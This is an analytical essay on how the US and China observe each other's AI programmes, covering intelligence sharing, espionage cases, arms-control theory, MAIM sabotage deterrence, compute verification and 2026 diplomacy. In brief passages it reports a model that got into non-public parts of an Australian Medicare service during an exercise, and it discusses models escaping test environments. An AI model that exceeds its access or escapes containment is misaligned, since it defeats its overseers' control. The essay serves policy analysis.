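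### What governments share with each other

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| Joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI | Operating; they published results on Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| International network of AI institutes | Operating; members compare methods and run joint exercises |
| Five Eyes intelligence sharing | Operating; what it covers on AI is secret |
| US plan to share findings on foreign AI with allies | Ordered in June 2026; no results published |
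| Monthly allied meetings on Chinese AI | Proposed by CNAS |

The British and American institutes have exchanged findings the longest. After UK AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, it passed the results to its American counterpart, SC Media reported. The two had already signed a memorandum on joint work, which FedScoop describes as an effort to create a common approach to testing.

The wider network began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU. Its early exercises used models anyone could download. In one, Singapore led tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili and Telugu. Exercises like this teach a small institute how to test models and show it whether a model's safeguards fail in the local language, but they don't give it access to any model it couldn't already get.

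The Five Eyes countries share a great deal of intelligence, but by custom they avoid spying on one another. The alliance is therefore much better placed to tell Britain about Chinese developers than about American ones. Other allies have been less restrained. In 1991 Pierre Marion, a former head of French foreign intelligence, said publicly that his service had spied on American companies, including IBM and Texas Instruments. No public evidence shows that a friendly government is now doing this to an American AI company, though such governments have a motive to.

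CNAS calls allied coordination on Chinese AI "limited and ad hoc" and wants the State Department to convene a core group of allies every month. The meetings would help governments that can't test every Chinese release themselves, but those governments would learn little about OpenAI, because the United States wouldn't want to discuss its own companies' secrets.

### What China can see

American developers publish a lot, and Chinese officials can read all of it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports the "Critical" cyber rating. OpenAI writes in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk. Chinese officials can also find the cost of a successful attack in UK AISI's report.

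American openness also informs other governments in less deliberate ways. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put years of executives' emails on the public record. Chinese engineers don't testify about DeepSeek in public, but in October former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee about the safety concerns that led them to leave (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026).

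Using the models is harder. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic extended its own ban to mostly Chinese-owned companies anywhere. After OpenAI's block, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service outside the mainland. Resellers also offer access, and distillers have used them heavily. But someone who buys Claude this way gets the filtered product and can't be certain that it is Claude, since a dishonest reseller could substitute a cheaper model.

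China can also download American open-weight models. In 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Meta's Llama. However, American open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Anthropic can do.

### Espionage, proved and alleged

In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied over a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while setting up a company in China. The defence argued that the files weren't secret, because thousands of Google employees could open them.

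To convict someone of economic espionage, American prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. They don't have to prove that that government received anything, so the verdict doesn't show what Beijing learned. The files were also about data centres, not model weights.

The other well-known cases are accusations that no court has tested. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in attacks on about 30 organisations. If so, part of the Chinese state has seen first-hand what Claude can do in an attack, which it could not have learned from a system card. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, and China denies it.

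### Two partial views

| | Washington, looking at open Chinese models | Beijing, looking at closed American models |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Can download them, remove the safeguards and keep a copy | None, except for weaker open-weight models |
| Secrecy of tests | The developer sees nothing | The developer can see the questions and close the account |
| Published safety findings | Fairly thin, though improving | Detailed, with some outside checks |
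| Models not yet released | Little public information | Occasional disclosures, as with Mythos Preview |

Washington can measure Chinese models better than Beijing can measure American ones, but Beijing can read more about how the other country's models behave and what worries their developers. CNAS complains that Western researchers and regulators have studied American systems closely while giving Chinese developers "a free pass". Chinese officials benefit from that scrutiny without having to fund it.

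Each government also has to guess how long the other country's developers hold back finished models. This may be easier for Beijing, because American companies tend to announce powerful models even when they won't sell them. Anthropic, for example, described what Mythos Preview could do while almost nobody was allowed to use it. If Chinese companies start withholding their best models without announcing them, Washington will know less about Chinese AI than Beijing knows about American AI.

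## Does knowing more about foreign AI make states safer?

A government that can't see what a rival is building tends to plan for something close to the worst case. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped bring the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The arms race continued even after this correction, and the Kennedy administration built its Minuteman force up to a thousand missiles.

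### What better knowledge could prevent

Governments can plan for the worst case with AI too. In an earlier example, Chinese internal models were anywhere from five to ten months behind American ones, depending on how long Chinese developers held finished models back. A cautious defence planner would assume five months. Good evidence that the gap was really ten months would weaken the argument for rushing safety tests to stay ahead.

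Knowing about foreign developers also gives defenders more time to prepare and helps officials interpret accidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed an incident in June in which one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. Australia, an American ally, could probably accept the explanation that this happened during an exercise. If a Chinese developer's model did the same to an American agency, officials who knew nothing about the developer's tests might well take it for a state attack.

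Rival governments also need information before they can agree on limits, since neither will hold back if it thinks the other is cheating. Checks could replace some existing restrictions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that American export controls on advanced chips cover more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses along with military ones. If the United States could verify how buyers used the chips, it could allow more sales.

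### How it could make matters worse

News of a rival's success can also speed up a race, as American politicians' reaction to DeepSeek's R1 suggests. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, each of which can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that discovers it is almost level with the leader has a strong reason to cut corners. But the teams in the model can't agree to slow down, and the same information would help most with such an agreement, so the result is mainly a warning about learning more without one.

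Information about facilities can also help an attacker. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported in May that the State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Data centres are large, can't move, and stop working without power and cooling. An analyst who measures a site's cooling towers to estimate its compute has therefore also identified a target for an attack.

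### Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states keep paying for arms races when a negotiated limit could leave both sides better off. Fear of secret cheating is only part of the answer, because a state could always prove its good faith by letting the other side inspect enough places. Coe and Vaynman argue that states resist such inspections because inspectors may also learn where a state's defences are weak.

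In the model, one state can arm secretly and the other tries to detect it. A deal rewards the first state for not arming, and it loses the reward if the other catches it. The deal has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency.** The chance of detection must be high enough that cheating doesn't pay.
- **Security.** The watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

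If we ignore the discount that the model applies to future gains, the first condition is:

[p + q(1 − p)] × reward ≥ p × gain from arming − cost of arming

p is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and q is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt. A state that cheats loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become known, or if its attempt fails and the watching state detects it.

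Suppose the reward is worth 10, the gain 40 and the cost 2. Suppose also that the watching state's own intelligence would detect 35% of attempts, and that inspections that raise the detection rate above 60% would expose the observed state to attack.

| Chance that secret arming succeeds | Detection needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29% | A deal without inspections |
| 20% | 50% | A deal with inspections |
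| 25% | 73% | No deal |

The numbers are invented, but they produce the theory's three possible outcomes. A fairly small rise in the chance of successful cheating can rule out a deal that both sides would have preferred to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman find all three outcomes in history. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They couldn't limit aircraft this way, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told the difference, but Britain refused to admit them, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were.

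In the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. A sensor at one production plant checked whether departing missiles were of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

The theory also suggests that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections before the 2003 war because he feared for his own safety. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman reject the view that he kept inspectors guessing to deter Iran. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspecting it could have helped someone kill him. China might likewise refuse to open a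 data centre for reasons unrelated to a dangerous model inside.

The historical evidence is good but not conclusive. Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can blame the inspections, so they may exaggerate in their memos how much the trade-off mattered. In the missile case, relations between Washington and Moscow were also improving for reasons that had little to do with inspection methods.

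### Where AI differs from missiles

Like a battleship, a large data centre takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. But like an aircraft factory, it can switch between uses, because the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions today and train a new model tomorrow. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar importance because cyber weapons, unlike warships, are not large objects that look different from civilian ones.

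An inspector could steal an AI model far more easily than a missile, because the model's weights are a file that could be copied and running elsewhere within days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore treats protection against theft as a basic requirement of any inspection system. Inspections could also reveal training methods, which a rival could use without copying any files.

A limit on compute also becomes weaker over time, whereas a limit on missiles stays much the same. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with a fixed amount of compute become rapidly more capable as methods and data improve. A compute limit that seemed safe when governments agreed to it could therefore allow a dangerous model a few years later.

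AI may be easier to inspect where civilian firms own the sites, play no part in national security and operate under a free press, because the trade-off between allowing inspections and protecting secrets is milder there. These conditions fit American developers better than Chinese ones, but less well than they used to. As American developers take on more work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, their buildings will contain more secrets that a foreign inspector might see.

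### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence that depends on each state seeing its rivals' AI projects. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain permanent dominance by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, so no state would have much reason to try.

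The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin with espionage, then covertly interfere with a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyber weapons, and finally bomb the site. The later steps all depend on the espionage, because a state has to find a project before it can sabotage it.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about false alarms, because a rumour that a rival is close to superintelligence could frighten a state into attacking. They suggest that states agree on escalation steps in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a project was keeping to its declared limits, so the inspecting state would learn fewer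 of its rival's secrets.

A simple calculation shows why false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose a state watches 100 large data centres, and one of them hosts a dangerous project. Its analysts correctly identify a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly flag an ordinary data centre 5% of the time. On average they will flag 0.9 dangerous sites and about 5 ordinary ones:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15%

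Even with analysts this good, only about one in seven flagged sites would be dangerous. A state that attacked on that evidence would usually hit a business serving ordinary customers.

Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists critics from MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), RAND and IAPS. They doubt that states could observe each other's projects well enough, and say that nobody has defined which projects would justify sabotage. They also fear escalation and think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. The doubt about observation seems the most serious, because outsiders have the most trouble seeing new training methods and internal models. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a launch is hard to miss, and each side mainly needs to know that its own missiles would survive an attack.

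*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. It says capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anybody recommended it, so the useful task is to make those threats more stable. According to Longterm Wiki, proponents also see mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a basis for later cooperation and verification.

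They may well be right that states would make such threats. But the reply doesn't show that states could see well enough to carry them out sensibly, and a state that is willing to attack but can't tell what it is attacking is more dangerous than one that is equally uninformed but unwilling to attack. The proposal also faces Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a state would have to admit inspectors from a rival that has promised to sabotage its data centres if the rival dislikes what they find. During the Cold War, the superpowers did agree to limit their missile defences, which left both vulnerable. But a country that thinks it is winning the AI race has less reason to accept such vulnerability than one that is level or behind.

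### What declarations and inspections could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out how states could check rules on AI by consent. It covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves ordinary businesses and university laboratories alone. The process has five parts:

1. A developer declares which models, data and code it has run on its large clusters, preferably through technology that keeps the details confidential.
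2. The verifier checks that the declared work really produced the declared models.
3. It tests whether those models comply with the rules.
4. It checks that the declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres.
5. It looks for hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips.

For the second part, the developer could save copies of a model at intervals during training. The verifier would pick one at random, repeat the next stretch of training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. The comparison would have to allow for small differences, because chips don't always give exactly the same result twice. A dishonest developer could also design code or data to fool the check, and researchers still need better tests for that.

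The fourth part is checking the computation a site's owner declares against the site's total output. The 100-megawatt site in an earlier example could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If its owner declared 1.8 × 10²⁶, the missing 4 × 10²⁵ would be enough to pre-train nearly three models like MiniMax's M4. The verifier would therefore need to estimate the site's total output quite precisely, because an error of 18% could hide that much computation.

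The paper proposes six largely separate ways to do these checks:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they ran | States may distrust the supplier; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declaration | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
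| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show how much computing took place; trusted computers repeat samples of it | Unsolved technical problems; separate trusted computers needed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals sources | Adversarial; hard for other countries to check |

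Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, and intelligence agencies already exist. The first three methods will probably be easy to evade until engineers have built and attacked working versions. Their tasks include designing chip security that rival states can examine for themselves and making tamper-proof enclosures for servers. The researchers found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but these approaches are still some way from producing a device that the Chinese army would allow into a data centre.

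Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. In the invented example above, a state's own intelligence detected 35% of cheating. If whistleblowers and interviews each caught another 20% independently, the chance of detection would be:

1 − (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 58%

That would be enough for the table's middle case, which needed 50%. But these checks may not be independent. A small team that believed in its project could defeat all three at once by keeping quiet, lying to inspectors and guarding its messages.

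How intrusive the checks are depends on the rule. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted one of the most demanding agreements, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

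The 16-chip limit is stricter than it may look. Under the assumptions used earlier for the 100-megawatt site, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so they would reach the approval threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the amount of computing that is banned. A cheat would have to link many small sites or find much more efficient methods, which is why the draft also restricts some research. Its drafters acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead and could leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it doesn't exist.

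### What governments are proposing now

Current diplomacy is much more modest. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact, which amount to human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Developers would be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", and independent experts could check whether they were managing the risks.

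UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Until then, it is unclear whether developers would have to disclose anything about internal models, or whether governments would share what they learned. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that can't test frontier models themselves.

Reports of risks and incidents would expose much less than inspections of data centres, so the compact should face a milder trade-off between transparency and security. They would also prove less, because a developer could leave things out. The independent checks could fill some of the gaps, but governments would have to agree on who carried them out. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral third party can in principle avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state is complying, provided both sides trust it. UK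 AISI has the skills to do this, but Beijing would have good reason to doubt its neutrality because it works closely with CAISI.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on global guardrails but needs the United States and China to join. Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces an AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This weakens its position, because it will be asking other governments for disclosures that it can't yet compel from developers in London.

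During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and China said it would be in November. As of 17 November, neither had announced a separate date.

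US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China should each be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. He also expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems, which China's public summary didn't mention. EconoTimes notes that neither government has said who would staff the warning channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack.

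A warning channel requires very little transparency, since a government can admit that a model has escaped without revealing how its developer trained it. But the government has to know about the incident first. If Washington or Beijing learns of it from a company's blog post, its warning will probably arrive after the other side has noticed the attack and started to guess who was behind it. It would help if developers reported incidents to their own governments faster, and this would not require either country to let in foreign inspectors.

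Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder it. Methods for testing whether a model can escape its test environment might be a good place to start, because both countries have an interest in containing their models. Sharing these methods would still require care, since a description of how models escape could help someone design one that does.
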